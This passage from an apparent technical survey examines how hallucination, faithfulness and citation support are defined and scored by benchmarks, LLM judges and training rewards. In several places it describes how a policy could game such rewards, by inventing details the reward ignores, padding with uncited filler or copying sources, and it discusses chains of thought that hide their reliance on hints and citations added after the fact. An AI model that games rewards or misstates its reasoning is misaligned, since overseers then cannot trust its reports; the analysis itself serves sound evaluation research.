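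The choice of grades also changes which models look best. The table gives hallucination rates for four of the ten models, with their ranks in brackets.

| Model | Unwanted only | Unwanted or questionable | Any grade |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 39.3% (1) | 52.5% (1) | 65.6% (joint 2) |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 44.3% (2) | 54.1% (2) | 62.3% (1) |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 49.2% (4) | 62.3% (5) | 83.6% (joint 7) |
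| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 52.5% (5) | 59.0% (4) | 65.6% (joint 2) |

Claude 3.5 Sonnet produced slightly fewer unwanted hallucinations than Gemini 1.5 Flash, but it looks much worse when all grades of hallucination are counted, because about 21% of its summaries contained only benign ones. The rates are high, and don't represent ordinary use, because Bao and colleagues chose summaries on which automatic detectors disagreed. Each model also contributed only about 60 summaries, so the three-point gap between GPT-4o and GPT-3.5-Turbo in the last column amounts to two summaries, though the 18-point gap between Claude and Gemini is harder to dismiss.

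*Halluscoring 2026*, the shared task on Arabic question answering, combines two datasets, HalluScore and HalluTruthQA, which have different guidelines. Only the HalluScore guideline makes an exception for hesitant wrong answers and "I don't know". Under the HalluTruthQA guideline, one incorrect, unsupported or misleading claim makes the whole response a hallucination, even if its main conclusion is right. Agreement between annotators was nearly as high on HalluTruthQA (a kappa of 0.92) as on HalluScore.

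Teams in the detection task trained their systems on a mixture of the two. Judging by the published split sizes, HalluTruthQA supplied about a third of the 4,705 training answers and none of the 1,030 test answers for unseen questions. The systems were therefore trained partly under one definition and scored under the other. How much this affected the scores depends on how many hedged errors HalluTruthQA contains, which the task paper doesn't report.

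One sample item has a false premise. The question was in which year the poet Nizar Qabbani graduated from Cairo University, but the reference answer is that he graduated from the University of Damascus in 1945. The model responded, "In the year 1945," and the annotators labelled this a hallucination. The response's only explicit claim is the date, which matches the reference, so a judge that checked only the date would pass it. To reach the annotators' verdict, a judge has to treat the question's premise as part of the answer.

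### Published hallucination rates

AI developers and benchmark companies publish "hallucination rates" that differ in how they are calculated as well as in how they define hallucination. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) divides the number of wrong answers by the total number of questions. On SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions, gpt-5-thinking-mini answered 22% of questions correctly and 26% incorrectly and declined to answer 52%, so its hallucination rate is 26%. The older o4-mini answered 24% correctly and 75% incorrectly and declined 1%, so its rate is 75%.

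Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025), in *AA-Omniscience*, a test of factual knowledge from the benchmarking company Artificial Analysis, describe the hallucination rate as the proportion of wrong guesses when the model doesn't know the answer. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* (2026) gives the current formula:

hallucination rate = incorrect / (incorrect + partial answers + not attempted)

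This formula leaves out correct answers. If the SimpleQA results contained no partial answers, it would give gpt-5-thinking-mini a rate of 26/78, or 33%, and o4-mini a rate of 75/76, or 99%. A third formula divides the errors by attempted questions only, which gives 54% and 76%. The rate for o4-mini, the older model, is about three times as high as the rate for gpt-5-thinking-mini under the first two formulas and 1.4 times as high under the third.

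The choice of formula can determine whether a model appears to have improved. Suppose a model receives 100 questions. It answers 60 correctly, 5 partly correctly and 15 wrongly, and declines the other 20. It hedges 5 of the wrong answers. A later version correctly answers the 20 questions that the first version declined and gives the same answers to the rest.

| Formula | First version | Later version |
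|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers / all questions | 15/100 = 15% | 15/100 = 15% |
| Wrong answers / all answers not fully correct | 15/40 = 37.5% | 15/20 = 75% |
| Wrong answers / attempted questions | 15/80 = 19% | 15/100 = 15% |
| Wrong answers without a hedge / all questions | 10/100 = 10% | 10/100 = 10% |

The later version answers more questions correctly and makes exactly the same mistakes, yet its hallucination rate doubles under Artificial Analysis's formula. The formula is defensible because it is meant to measure what a model does when it lacks the answer, and the later version never abstains. But readers can easily mistake the result for the share of answers that are false.

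Strong models can therefore rank very differently on knowledge and hallucination. *Behold Mythos!*, deeplearning.ai's report on the release of Claude Fable 5, lists the model as first for accuracy on AA-Omniscience but 15th for avoiding hallucination. In the results for version 1.1, Claude Fable 5.1 had the highest accuracy (68%) and Gemini 4 Argon had the lowest hallucination rate (4%). Gemini 4 Carbon had the highest net score, which rewards correct answers, penalises wrong ones and ignores refusals.

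For longer responses, the hallucination rate also depends on whether claims or whole responses are counted. A chart in the GPT-5 system card, the technical report OpenAI published with the model, plots both the share of claims that are incorrect and the share of responses with at least one major incorrect claim on one axis labelled "Hallucination Rate". OpenAI's o3 had a slightly lower rate than GPT-4o when claims were counted (12.7% against 12.9%) but a slightly higher rate when responses were counted (22.0% against 20.6%).

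Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview has separate sections for factual hallucinations, false premises and input hallucinations. Anthropic reports that on factual questions without access to sources, Claude Mythos 5.1 abstained less often than Mythos 5 and gave both more correct and more incorrect answers. Its net accuracy was slightly lower. Whether these results are an improvement depends on how much worse a wrong answer is than an abstention.

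In the system card for Claude Opus 5, Anthropic also reports a "surprising number" of cases where the model confidently stated an answer it was unsure about. This fault falls outside all three definitions if the answer is right, because the problem is the mismatch between the model's stated and actual confidence.

A single organisation may also use more than one definition. Artificial Analysis tests answers against facts about the world in AA-Omniscience, but in Harvey LAB-AA, its version of a legal benchmark, it checks finished work against the documents supplied with each task. Harvey LAB-AA gives no credit to work that contains a material hallucination, even if the work meets every rubric criterion, so the definition of hallucination can override the rest of the rubric.

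Readers can convert one rate into another only if the developer publishes the counts and the method. In Fortune's *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics amid rare delay* (2026), the Stanford researchers Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy complained that the system card for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra doesn't always properly explain how the company ran its evaluations.

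## Faithfulness to a source and factual correctness

A claim can be true without appearing in the source, so a response can fail a faithfulness criterion but pass a factual correctness criterion. The two criteria differ most in question answering, where the source is often just a reference answer of one or two words. Valjakka and colleagues wrote both criteria as formulas and measured how a judge's verdicts change when one replaces the other.

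### Two formulas

Let a be an answer, R the reference answers for its question, and claims(a) the claims in a. A value of 1 marks a hallucination.

y_faith(a, R) = 1 if claims(a) contains a claim c such that R ⊭ c, and 0 otherwise

y_fact(a, R) = 1 if claims(a) contains a claim c such that R ⊨ ¬c, or such that c is verifiable and not true, and 0 otherwise

The symbol ⊭ means "does not entail". A claim is verifiable if it contains a specific detail, such as a date, a name or a number, and it is true if the human annotators judged it correct. The annotators first compared each claim with the reference, and checked Wikipedia or searched the web only when the reference wasn't enough to judge the claim.

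One question in the study is which city the River Yarra flows through, and the reference answer is "Melbourne". The formulas classify some possible answers as follows.

| Answer | y_faith | y_fact |
|---|---|---|
| "Melbourne" | 0 | 0 |
| "Melbourne, the capital of Victoria" (true) | 1 | 0 |
| "Melbourne, Australia's friendliest city" (too vague to check) | 1 | 0 |
| "Melbourne, founded in 1935" (the year was 1835) | 1 | 1 |
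| "Sydney" | 1 | 1 |
| "I'm not sure" | 0 | 0 |

If the reference is true, y_faith flags every answer that y_fact flags, because a true text cannot entail a false claim. Faithfulness is therefore the stricter criterion. A judge that applied it perfectly would disagree with factual correctness labels only by rejecting factually correct answers.

This no longer holds if the reference is wrong, as in the Golden Gate Bridge example. Even y_fact then flags an answer that corrects the mistake, because it contradicts the reference. "Factual correctness" in this sense still depends on the quality of the reference.

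### Changing the criterion in the judge's prompt

Valjakka and colleagues took about 100 questions from each of three datasets: TriviaQA (trivia), HotpotQA (questions that require combining several facts) and TruthfulQA (questions that invite common misconceptions). Three small open models, Llama-3-8B, Gemma-2-9B and Mistral-7B, answered every question. One annotator labelled the 900 answers for factual correctness, marking 401 as hallucinations and the other 499 as acceptable. Agreement between two annotators, measured by kappa, was 0.808 across all three datasets and 0.690 on TruthfulQA alone.

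Seven models then judged the same answers. Under the faithfulness prompt, a claim is a hallucination if the reference contradicts it or doesn't support it, and the judge may not use outside knowledge. Under the factual-correctness prompt, only contradictions and specific falsehoods are hallucinations, and a detail isn't contradicted just because the reference omits it. Each arrow in the table goes from the faithfulness prompt to the factual-correctness prompt.

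| Judge | Acceptable answers rejected (of 499) | Hallucinations accepted (of 401) | Kappa with the annotator, Mistral answers only |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 381 → 76 | 4 → 47 | 0.021 → 0.619 |
| GPT-5-mini | 255 → 58 | 15 → 66 | 0.194 → 0.626 |
| GPT-5-nano | 172 → 65 | 50 → 90 | 0.389 → 0.601 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 84 → 54 | 43 → 58 | 0.693 → 0.706 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 278 → 95 | 48 → 122 | 0.213 → 0.428 |
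| Gemma-2-9B | 181 → 51 | 61 → 136 | 0.378 → 0.496 |
| Llama-3-8B | 216 → 26 | 108 → 260 | 0.278 → 0.218 |

Under the faithfulness prompt, GPT-5.4 rejected 297 of Mistral's 300 answers, including 144 of the 147 acceptable ones. Its kappa is close to zero because a judge that rejects nearly everything can hardly agree with anyone beyond chance. Mistral wrote longer answers than the other two models, so they probably contained more details that a short reference couldn't support.

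Every judge also accepted more hallucinations under the factual-correctness prompt, and for GPT-5.4 the share rose from 1% to 12%. Agreement with the annotator still improved because wrongly rejected answers fell by much more. A developer who cares far more about false claims than about lost detail could reasonably prefer the stricter criterion.

Llama-3-8B is the exception. With the factual-correctness prompt, its kappa fell on Mistral's answers and on its own (from 0.370 to 0.303), but rose on Gemma's. It accepted 65% of all hallucinations, even though it had passed the check on simple examples. Valjakka and colleagues conclude that it understood the rule but couldn't apply it reliably to realistic answers. Lack of knowledge may be part of the reason, because judging faithfulness only requires comparing two texts, whereas judging factual correctness requires knowing whether an added detail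 is true.

### Was it the criterion?

The factual-correctness prompt is also longer than the faithfulness prompt and includes a decision tree, so Valjakka and colleagues tested short and structured versions of both criteria with GPT-5-mini. The table gives the model's kappa with the annotator on all 900 answers and, in brackets, the number of acceptable answers it rejected.

| Criterion | Short prompt | Structured prompt |
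|---|---|---|
| Faithfulness | 0.409 (266) | 0.305 (317) |
| Factual correctness | 0.714 (60) | 0.739 (56) |

Switching between the faithfulness and factual correctness criteria changed 30% of the verdicts with the short prompts and 34% with the structured ones. Switching from the short to the structured prompt changed only 4% of the verdicts under factual correctness and had little effect on agreement with the human labels. Under faithfulness, which was the wrong criterion for these labels, it changed 10% of the verdicts and lowered agreement by 0.104. The structured prompt, a decision tree, includes an explicit question about whether the answer adds any unsupported claim, which probably led GPT-5-mini to apply the strict rule more consistently.

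Another experiment tested whether true elaborations cause the wrong rejections. Valjakka and colleagues had GPT-5.6 Sol cut the 140 answers that both annotators had accepted down to the core answer, without adding or rewording anything. People who couldn't see the reference or the judge's label then checked whether the core answer had survived, and two answers failed this check. In the remaining 138, the average length fell from 48 words to 16. GPT-5-mini, using the faithfulness prompt, wrongly rejected 52.9% of the full answers and 23.2% of the shortened ones. Forty-five answers changed from rejected to accepted, and four changed the other way.

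Elaboration therefore accounts for more than half of these wrong rejections, at least for this judge. The remaining 23.2% may also include rejections caused by elaboration, because the people checking the shortened answers didn't have to confirm that every elaboration was gone. The deletions also shorten answers and remove hedges and disclaimers, so the experiment doesn't separate the effect of true factual additions from that of other surplus text.

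A model trained only to recognise entailment applies strict faithfulness in its most extreme form. Valjakka and colleagues gave one such model, a version of T5-11B, the reference as the premise and the answer as the conclusion. It rejected 468 of the 499 acceptable answers (94%), and its kappa with the annotator never exceeded 0.053. Lowering its threshold from 0.5 to 0.01, the best value in hindsight, raised kappa to between 0.217 and 0.395, still well below that of the better model judges.

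A related problem is that word overlap can misclassify correct answers as hallucinations. The ROUGE-L thresholds that best matched the human labels were between 0.03 and 0.07, far below the 0.3 and 0.5 used in earlier hallucination research. Suppose a model answers, "The Yarra passes through Melbourne, the capital of Victoria, and then flows into the sea at Port Phillip Bay." One of the answer's 19 words matches the one-word reference, so its precision is 1/19 and its recall is 1. Their harmonic mean, the usual combined score, is 0.10. Either of the earlier thresholds would classify this correct answer as a hallucination.

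The study has limits that matter for rubric rewards. All questions were in English, the references were short, and small models wrote the answers. The main labels come from one annotator, and nobody recorded how often that annotator needed outside sources. Length limits cut off 258 of the 900 answers, and the judges agreed with the annotator less often on these. Agreement also fell with length among complete answers. With the factual-correctness prompt, the three best judges disagreed with the annotator on 4–5% of answers of up to 32 tokens but on 18–19% of complete answers of at least 96 tokens. Policies trained on rubrics usually write responses much longer than 96 tokens. The study measured labels and trained no models, so it shows which answers a reward would penalise but not what a policy would learn.

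### Default readings of the same words

GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.7 had very different error counts under the faithfulness prompt but similar ones under the factual-correctness prompt. Both were leading models, so capability alone doesn't explain the gap. Valjakka and colleagues conclude that a judge's default interpretation of an ambiguous criterion is part of the evaluation design. They don't identify why the two models differ.

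Their faithfulness prompt is less ambiguous than this conclusion suggests. Taken literally, it makes "the capital of Victoria" a hallucination, because the one-word reference doesn't support the phrase and the judge may not use outside knowledge. Claude must have accepted many such additions anyway, perhaps because it treated only the answer to the question as the "claim" and ignored the surrounding detail. Its high agreement with the annotator therefore doesn't prove that it followed the instructions better. A developer who wanted strict faithfulness might find that GPT-5.4 followed the prompt more closely. The study can't show which model did, because nobody labelled the answers for faithfulness.

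Human graders also develop stable readings of an unclear rule. *A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners* (2026) compared model judges with professional examiners on essays from the Thai bar exam. In one group of three disputed cases, all six raters agreed on which legal citation the candidate had left out, but the marking rules didn't specify the score for such an answer. One examiner was strict every time, two examiners always chose the upper band, and the three model judges always chose the middle one. A similar split appeared among 29 raters. Whichever reading a developer treats as correct, some careful and consistent graders will appear inaccurate.

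Judges can also share a default interpretation that differs from the intended one. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, all the language-model judges erred in the same direction where human raters relied on conventions missing from the rubric, such as comparing an essay with other learners' essays. Literal reading is one of several explanations the paper considers. Agreement between several judges is therefore weak evidence that they apply the intended definition. More detailed rubrics reduce the problem but don't remove it because, as *Ambiguity Collapse by LLMs* (2026) points out, a judge still has to decide whether a borderline case fits a criterion.

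### Supported or merely not contradicted

Some evaluation libraries use the same name for metrics with different rules. Ragas and DeepEval, which both test systems that retrieve documents before answering, calculate "faithfulness" as the share of claims that are acceptable. Ragas accepts a claim if a judge can infer it from the retrieved text, whereas DeepEval accepts any claim that doesn't contradict that text.

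Suppose the retrieved text mentions only that the Yarra flows through Melbourne, and the response is "The Yarra flows through Melbourne, which was founded in 1935." The first claim is supported, and the second is false but on a point the text doesn't cover. The response scores 0.5 under the Ragas rule and 1.0 under the DeepEval rule. DeepEval's rule corresponds to only the first half of y_fact, which concerns contradiction, so it is more lenient than both formulas. A policy rewarded by it could invent any detail the retrieved text doesn't mention without losing reward. However, Confident AI, the company behind DeepEval, elsewhere describes the metric as counting claims "supported by the retrieved context". It also offers a setting that penalises ambiguous claims.

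Judge prompts in research papers vary just as much:

- *Co-Evolving Structured Knowledge and Reasoning in Language Models* (2026) checks facts extracted from a document and counts a fact as hallucinated if it is true only according to outside knowledge.
- *HalluScan* (2026) has the judge assess claims against both the supplied context and general knowledge, although its formula for the "faithfulness score" mentions only support by the context.
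- *Play Favorites* (2025) allows a model to use its own knowledge, "even if unverifiable", unless the task requires grounding in the context, as summarisation does.
- *Rethinking Faithfulness in LLMs* (2026) tests whether a model answers only from the context and responds "I don't know" when the context is insufficient.
- *HalluScore* (2026), the benchmark behind one of the datasets in *Halluscoring 2026*, uses "faithfulness hallucination" for an answer that misinterprets the question.

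Under the *HalluScore* definition, a response that correctly describes the Yarra's course is unfaithful if the user asked for the river's length, even if a document fully supports the response. The response could also be faithful to the retrieved text as a whole but cite the wrong passage for a claim.

### Faithfulness to an image

For models that process images, the source can be a picture. In *V-Rubrics*, Tian, Li and colleagues (2026) trained such a model with three kinds of criteria. For a chart showing sales of 20 in 2019 and 40 in 2020, "States that the 2020 bar reads 40" would test visual faithfulness, which is agreement with the image. "Concludes that sales doubled" would test reasoning consistency, which is whether the conclusion follows from what is visible. "Answers in one sentence" would test instruction following. Gemini 3 Pro wrote 352,938 criteria for 50,248 examples, given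 each example's image, question and reference answer. About 59% of the criteria concern visual faithfulness.

The judge that applies these criteria during training receives the response and the text of each criterion, but not the image, so in practice a response counts as visually faithful if it agrees with Gemini's account of the image. If Gemini had misread the bar as 45, a response with the correct value of 40 would fail. Tian and colleagues acknowledge that such mistakes pass directly into the reward.

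Most of the criteria also list facts that a response should contain. An invented object lowers the reward only if it violates one of the "pitfall" criteria, which describe common mistakes. The reward therefore mainly measures how many expected facts a response includes, while y_faith measures whether everything in the response is supported. A short, accurate description can receive a low reward and still score perfectly on y_faith.

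The reward combines the final answer with the rubric:

R = α·R_ans + (1 − α)·Σ ρ·s

Here R_ans is 1 if the final answer is right, s is 1 if the response meets a criterion, ρ is that criterion's share of the total positive weight and α sets the balance between the two parts. Breaking a pitfall criterion cancels the credit from both. In their main version, Tian and colleagues calculate an advantage for each criterion separately and apply it only to part of the response:

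A_t = α·z(R_ans) + (1 − α)·Σ ρ·z(s)·M_t

The function z is the GRPO advantage formula, applied to one score at a time. M_t is 1 for every token up to the end of the sentence that the judge cites as evidence, and 0 after it. If a response reads the chart correctly in its second sentence and invents a detail in its fifth, the fifth sentence therefore gets no credit for the correct reading. If the cited sentence can't be located, the advantage applies to the whole response.

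Qwen3-VL-8B-Instruct averaged 67.6 on four tests of general and academic knowledge. Tian and colleagues fine-tuned it on worked examples, which lowered the average to 64.9. Reinforcement learning with only the final-answer reward then raised it to 66.3, and adding the rubric raised it to 68.0, only 0.4 points above the original model. Combining the rubric's criteria into one score for the whole response gave 67.7, so most of the rubric's benefit came from the criteria themselves. On seven tests of visual mathematics, charts and logic, the original model scored 58.6, compared with 61.9 after training with the final-answer reward and 62.5 with the rubric added.

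All of these tests measure accuracy, and no training run used the visual-faithfulness criteria alone. The results show that the rubric improved final answers slightly, but not whether the model became less likely to describe things that aren't in the image.

### Faithfulness of stated reasoning

Reasoning consistency in *V-Rubrics* is about whether a conclusion follows from the stated observations. A model can write a valid argument even if it reached the answer in another way. Researchers also use "faithfulness" to describe whether a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before answering, reflects the process that produced the answer. This sense of the word doesn't involve a source document, and a chain of thought can be unfaithful even if every statement in it is true.

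Young (2026), in *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure*, shows that rates of this kind of faithfulness depend heavily on the classifier. The experiment used 498 multiple-choice questions and added hints that pointed to a wrong answer, for example a professor's suggestion. Twelve open-weight models switched to the hinted answer in 10,276 cases. A chain of thought counted as faithful if it acknowledged the hint as a factor. Young classified the same cases in three ways:

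- **Text patterns:** a program searched for 38 patterns, such as a mention of the professor's suggestion. It classed 74.4% as faithful.
- **Patterns and a panel:** three models voted on the cases that the patterns had missed. This raised the rate to 82.6%.
- **Claude Sonnet 4:** the model judged whether the hint had served as a reason for the answer. It classed 69.7% as faithful.

The largest disagreement was over hints that stated someone's opinion. A typical chain of thought mentions that the professor suggested B, works through the chemistry and reports also arriving at B. The pattern search accepts this because it mentions the hint. Sonnet rejects it because the text presents the answer as the result of independent analysis. For these hints, the patterns and panel classed 97.3% of cases as faithful and Sonnet classed 53.9%. The patterns and panel accepted 883 cases that Sonnet rejected,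 and Sonnet accepted two that they rejected. The kappa between the two methods was 0.06.

For hints related to the grader, the rates were much closer, at 80.6% and 77.7%, but the two methods still disagreed on 19% of the cases. The patterns and panel accepted 313 cases that Sonnet rejected, and Sonnet accepted 230 that they rejected, so the disagreements mostly cancelled out in the rates. Young concludes that the choice of classifier barely matters for these hints, but the individual verdicts suggest that it does.

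The classifier also affects which models look most faithful. Qwen3.5-27B ranked first of the 12 models with the patterns and panel (98.9%) but seventh with Sonnet (68.3%), while OLMo-3.1-32B rose from ninth to third with Sonnet. DeepSeek-R1's rate was 94.8% with the patterns and panel and 74.8% with Sonnet. *Reasoning models don't always say what they think* (2025) had reported 39% for DeepSeek-R1, using a different prompt and model version.

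Young attributes the gap to a difference between two constructs, mentioning a hint and depending on it. The wording given to the model judges doesn't explain this difference. The companion paper, *Lie to Me* (2026), used the same prompt template for Sonnet and the panel, although Sonnet saw up to 8,000 characters of each chain of thought and the panel up to 4,000. The order of the steps matters more, because once a pattern matches, no model checks whether the hint served as a reason. The procedure therefore applies the "mention" definition to most cases, regardless of the panel's prompt.

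The comparison between Sonnet and the combined method is more reliable than the figures for patterns alone. Young's pattern-only rates average about 74% across models but about 82% across hint types, although both breakdowns cover the same cases. The study also has no human labels, and all three classifiers read only the visible text, so they can detect whether a model admits to using a hint but not what else influenced the answer.

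Other measures use the model's internal workings. *Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) calculates, among other things, how the probabilities of the answers change when parts of the text are hidden from the model's attention mechanism. The paper tested its measures on two models whose expected order was known in advance. Most measures reproduced that order, but one reversed it, and the difference was statistically significant. Researchers who avoid text classifiers therefore still have to choose between definitions.

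These choices could soon affect training directly. *Position* (2026), which argues for training models to be self-consistent, proposes using measures of faithful reasoning as training objectives. One such measure changes the factors that a model called decisive and checks whether its answer changes accordingly. A reward based on that test would favour accurate descriptions of the model's own behaviour, whereas a policy could satisfy Young's pattern search just by mentioning every hint.

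## Attribution: when a citation counts as support

A citation ties a claim to a particular source. Anyone who rewards citations has to decide how much of a sentence the cited source must support and how to treat sentences that cite nothing.

### Attributable to identified sources

Rashkin, Nikolaev and colleagues (2021), in *Measuring Attribution in Natural Language Generation Models*, defined the standard Attributable to Identified Sources (AIS). A sentence s is attributable to a source P if a typical reader would agree with the statement "According to P, s". Suppose P is a short biography that gives George Harrison's date of birth as 25 February 1943 and the release date of his first solo album, *Wonderwall Music*, as November 1968. The sentence "Harrison was 25 when *Wonderwall Music* came out" is attributable to P because the reader can work out his age from the two dates, even though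 the biography doesn't mention it.

In a conversation, a model might answer only "He was 25 years old." Readers then need the earlier turns to know who "he" is and which moment the answer refers to. Rashkin and colleagues apply the test to this completed meaning, and their annotators work in two stages:

1. The annotator reads the output and any earlier conversation, but not the source, and decides whether all of the information is understandable.
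2. If it is, the annotator reads the source and decides whether it fully supports all of that information.

The first stage hides the source because annotators might otherwise use it to fill the gaps in an unclear answer.

In the second stage, the annotator must be able to infer every part of the output directly from the source, and one unsupported phrase fails the whole output. Misleading wording, missing context and slightly changed details also count as failures. As in other source-based definitions, it doesn't matter whether the output is true. Annotators still have to use some judgement about what a reader can "directly infer". For example, a source that lists the running times of three films supports a total for the *Lord of the Rings* trilogy only if the reader knows that those films make up the trilogy.

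Five annotators rated each output, and they agreed fairly well on the second stage, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.69 to 0.79 across four datasets. Two of the paper's authors rated 50 examples from each of two datasets. The annotators agreed less with these two (0.61 and 0.54), mostly because the authors were stricter. In many of the disputed question-answering cases, the response and the document named a person differently, for example by full name in one and surname in the other, which left some doubt about whether they meant the same person.

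The published AIS rates cover only outputs that passed the first stage, which can make a poor model look good. On one question-answering dataset, a small language model had an AIS rate of 82.6% before fine-tuning and 87.9% after it. But annotators understood only 43% of its outputs before fine-tuning, compared with 99% afterwards. As a share of all outputs, the AIS rates are about 36% and 87%.

Strict attribution also favours copying. On news summaries, a system that only copied sentences from the article scored 99.4%, one that wrote its own sentences scored 87.2%, and the journalists' highlights scored 54.1%. A policy rewarded only for attribution could learn to quote its sources instead of summarising them.

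### Correct, complete and faithful citations

AIS concerns an output and its sources taken together. Individual citations raise further questions, which Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2024), in *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions*, separate. Three of the properties they discuss matter for rewards:

- **Correctness:** the cited document supports the statement.
- **Completeness**, which they call comprehensiveness: the citations cover all the key points in the answer.
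- **Faithfulness:** the model actually relied on the cited document.

Suppose a response reads, "Harrison's first solo album was *Wonderwall Music* [1]. It includes recordings from Bombay," and source 1 is the biography. The citation in the first sentence is correct, but the response's citations are incomplete because the second sentence has none. The response as a whole isn't attributable to the biography because the biography doesn't mention Bombay.

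Wallat and colleagues call a citation faithful only if the model retrieved the document, the document supports the statement, and the document causally affected the statement. Faithfulness is therefore stricter than correctness, which doesn't require the causal effect. For example, a model that already knows the capital of Germany may answer "Berlin" from memory and then look for a document that agrees. Its answer and citation would be identical to those of a model that learned the answer from the document, so a judge that reads only the response and the source can't tell the two apart.

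Wallat and colleagues call this behaviour post-rationalisation, and they looked for it in Command R+, a model trained to answer with citations. They took short phrases that the model had cited, such as "Emperor penguin", added each one to a different document and asked the question again. When the model repeated the phrase, it cited the altered document 12% of the time if that document was random, 55% if the model had earlier cited it for something else, and 57% if it was relevant but previously uncited.

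The paper's abstract says that up to 57% of citations lack faithfulness, which is a stronger claim than the experiment supports. The test measures how often planting a phrase in a document leads the model to cite it, not how many ordinary citations are unfaithful. A relevant document with the answer pasted into it does contain that answer, and the model may have used it. Wallat and colleagues acknowledge that the test assumes the added text doesn't change how the model reaches its answer. The experiment shows that matching words can lead a model to cite a document, at least for the model tested.

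The terminology for attribution is also inconsistent. Wallat and colleagues use "citation correctness" for what, they point out, some researchers call "answer faithfulness". "Precision" can mean either how relevant a cited text is or how well it supports the sentence that cites it.

### Four rewards for citations

**DR Tulu.** Shao, Asai and colleagues (2026), in *DR Tulu*, trained a model for "deep research", which means searching the web repeatedly and writing a long report with citations. Their citation reward starts by splitting the report into claims. For each claim c with citations, a judge reads all the cited snippets together and gives two scores:

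- support: r = 1 if the snippets fully support the claim, 0.5 if they partially support it and 0 if they don't support it
- relevance: p = 1 if the snippets are relevant to the claim and 0 if they aren't

If a claim has no citation, the judge decides whether it needed one. A claim that did gets r = 0 and a claim that didn't gets r = 1, with p = 1 in both cases. The scores combine as follows:

f(c) = 2·r·p / (r + p), or 0 if both are 0

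R_cit = 0.6 · (mean of f over all claims) + 0.4 · (share of cited IDs that match a retrieved snippet)

This formula gives partial support a score of 0.67 instead of 0.5, because f = 2 · 0.5 · 1 / 1.5. The relevance score rarely affects the result, because f is 0 whenever support is 0, and snippets that support part of a claim are bound to be relevant to it. Since the judge reads the snippets together, adding a useless citation to a well-supported claim need not lower the score. A sentence that needs no citation, such as "There are several factors to consider", gets the full 1.0, so adding three such sentences to a report consisting of one partially supported claim raises its mean score on this part from 0.67 to 0.92.

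The reward may also encourage copying, as strict attribution does. Shao and colleagues mention word-for-word copying as a way to raise citation precision. Their system can add negative criteria during training to discourage it.

*DEEPRUBRIC* (Zhu, Wei and colleagues, 2026) uses the same formula for f and prints its judge prompts, which it adapts from DR Tulu. Under these prompts, a statement is "fully supported" if "most information" in it comes from the snippet, though the two should also be almost identical. It is "partially supported" if the snippet supports more than half of it but a small portion is missing from the snippet or contradicts it. The two grades overlap, and a sentence with one wrong figure can still earn 0.67.

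Zhu and colleagues also changed the format component, which is 40% of the score. Their version rewards citing up to six different sources and spreading them through the report, and it discounts citations attached to very short pieces of text. The citation reward makes up 20% of the total reward.

**CaRR.** The Citation-aware Rubric Rewards of Zhang, Lv and colleagues (2026), in *Chaining the Evidence*, are for questions that require several linked searches. Before training, a model splits each question into single facts about unnamed entities, and each fact becomes a criterion. A response meets a criterion only if it passes three checks:

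1. The response names every entity in the criterion.
2. The cited web pages, taken together, fully support the criterion with those names filled in.
3. A chain of supported criteria links it to the final answer.

The question "Whose first solo album came out in November 1968 and includes recordings from Bombay?" has three criteria: the album is the musician's first solo album, came out in November 1968 and includes recordings from Bombay. Suppose a response names Harrison as the musician but gives the album as the Beatles' "White Album", which also came out in November 1968. The response's citations may fully support the date, but it gets no credit for the date because no supported criterion connects that album to Harrison as a solo artist.

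If R_o is 1 for a correct final answer and 0 otherwise, and R_r is the share of criteria met, the total reward is

R = 0.7·R_o + 0.3·R_o·(R_r / highest R_r in the group)

A response with a wrong final answer therefore gets nothing, however good its citations are.

Zhang and colleagues trained a 4-billion-parameter model with and without the connection check, and average accuracy on four search benchmarks was 36.6% with the check and 31.9% without. They explain that without the check, the model learned to satisfy criteria with entities unrelated to the answer. The judge seems reliable, since it matched human verdicts on 95.1% of 164 criteria, though these came from only ten responses.

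In *ATTRICITE*, Choi, Guo and colleagues (2026) give the policy a passage from a published paper with its citation removed. The policy searches an academic database and receives a reward of 1 if it selects the paper that the author cited, and 0 otherwise. No judge checks whether the selected paper supports the passage. The policy therefore receives no reward for selecting a different paper with better evidence, and if the author cited the wrong paper, it must select that paper to be rewarded. Choi and colleagues describe their task as identifying the source, and leave checking support to a later stage.

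All four rewards encourage or require the policy to cite sources that it retrieved, which is the first condition for faithfulness. None of them tests whether the source affected the answer. A direct test would change the relevant information in the source and run the policy again, but this would require at least one extra response per citation tested.

### One sentence under each definition

Suppose a response contains the sentence "*Wonderwall Music* was George Harrison's first solo album, came out in November 1968 and includes recordings from Bombay," and cites the biography. The biography supports the first two facts. The third is true, but the biography doesn't mention it. The table also includes the grades that *Support Evaluation for the TREC 2024 RAG Track* (Thakur, Pradeep and colleagues, 2025) used to compare human and model judges.

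| Definition | Verdict on the sentence | Score |
|---|---|---|
| AIS | Not attributable, because one part lacks support | 0 |
| TREC 2024 | Partial support | 0.5 |
| DR Tulu | Partial support, on the ordinary meaning of the grades | 0.67 |
| DeepRubric | Full or partial support, because two thirds is both "most" and "more than half" | 1 or 0.67 |
| CaRR | Doesn't apply, because the criteria come from the question | None for the sentence |
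| AttriCite | Doesn't apply, because nobody checks support | None for the sentence |

CaRR scores a fact in the response only if the user's question contains the same fact. For the question about the album from Bombay, the response would meet two of three criteria. The formula divides by the highest score in the group, so the total reward would be 0.90 if another response met all three criteria and 1.00 if no response did better. If the question had asked only for Harrison's first solo album, no criterion would have covered the recordings in Bombay, and the policy could have invented that detail without losing reward.

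For DR Tulu and DeepRubric, the score also depends on how the writer arranges the facts:

| Arrangement | Mean of f |
|---|---|
| All three facts in one cited sentence, graded as fully supported | 1.00 |
| All three facts in one cited sentence, graded as partially supported | 0.67 |
| Three sentences with one fact each, all citing the biography | 0.67 |
| Two facts in a cited sentence, the third in an uncited sentence that needs a citation | 0.50 |
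| The third fact left out | 1.00 |

The fourth arrangement is the most honest way to present all three facts because it credits the biography only with what the biography contains. However, it gets the lowest score. If the judge follows the "most information" wording, the policy loses no reward by attaching an unsupported detail to two supported ones.

### Strict and lenient support in practice

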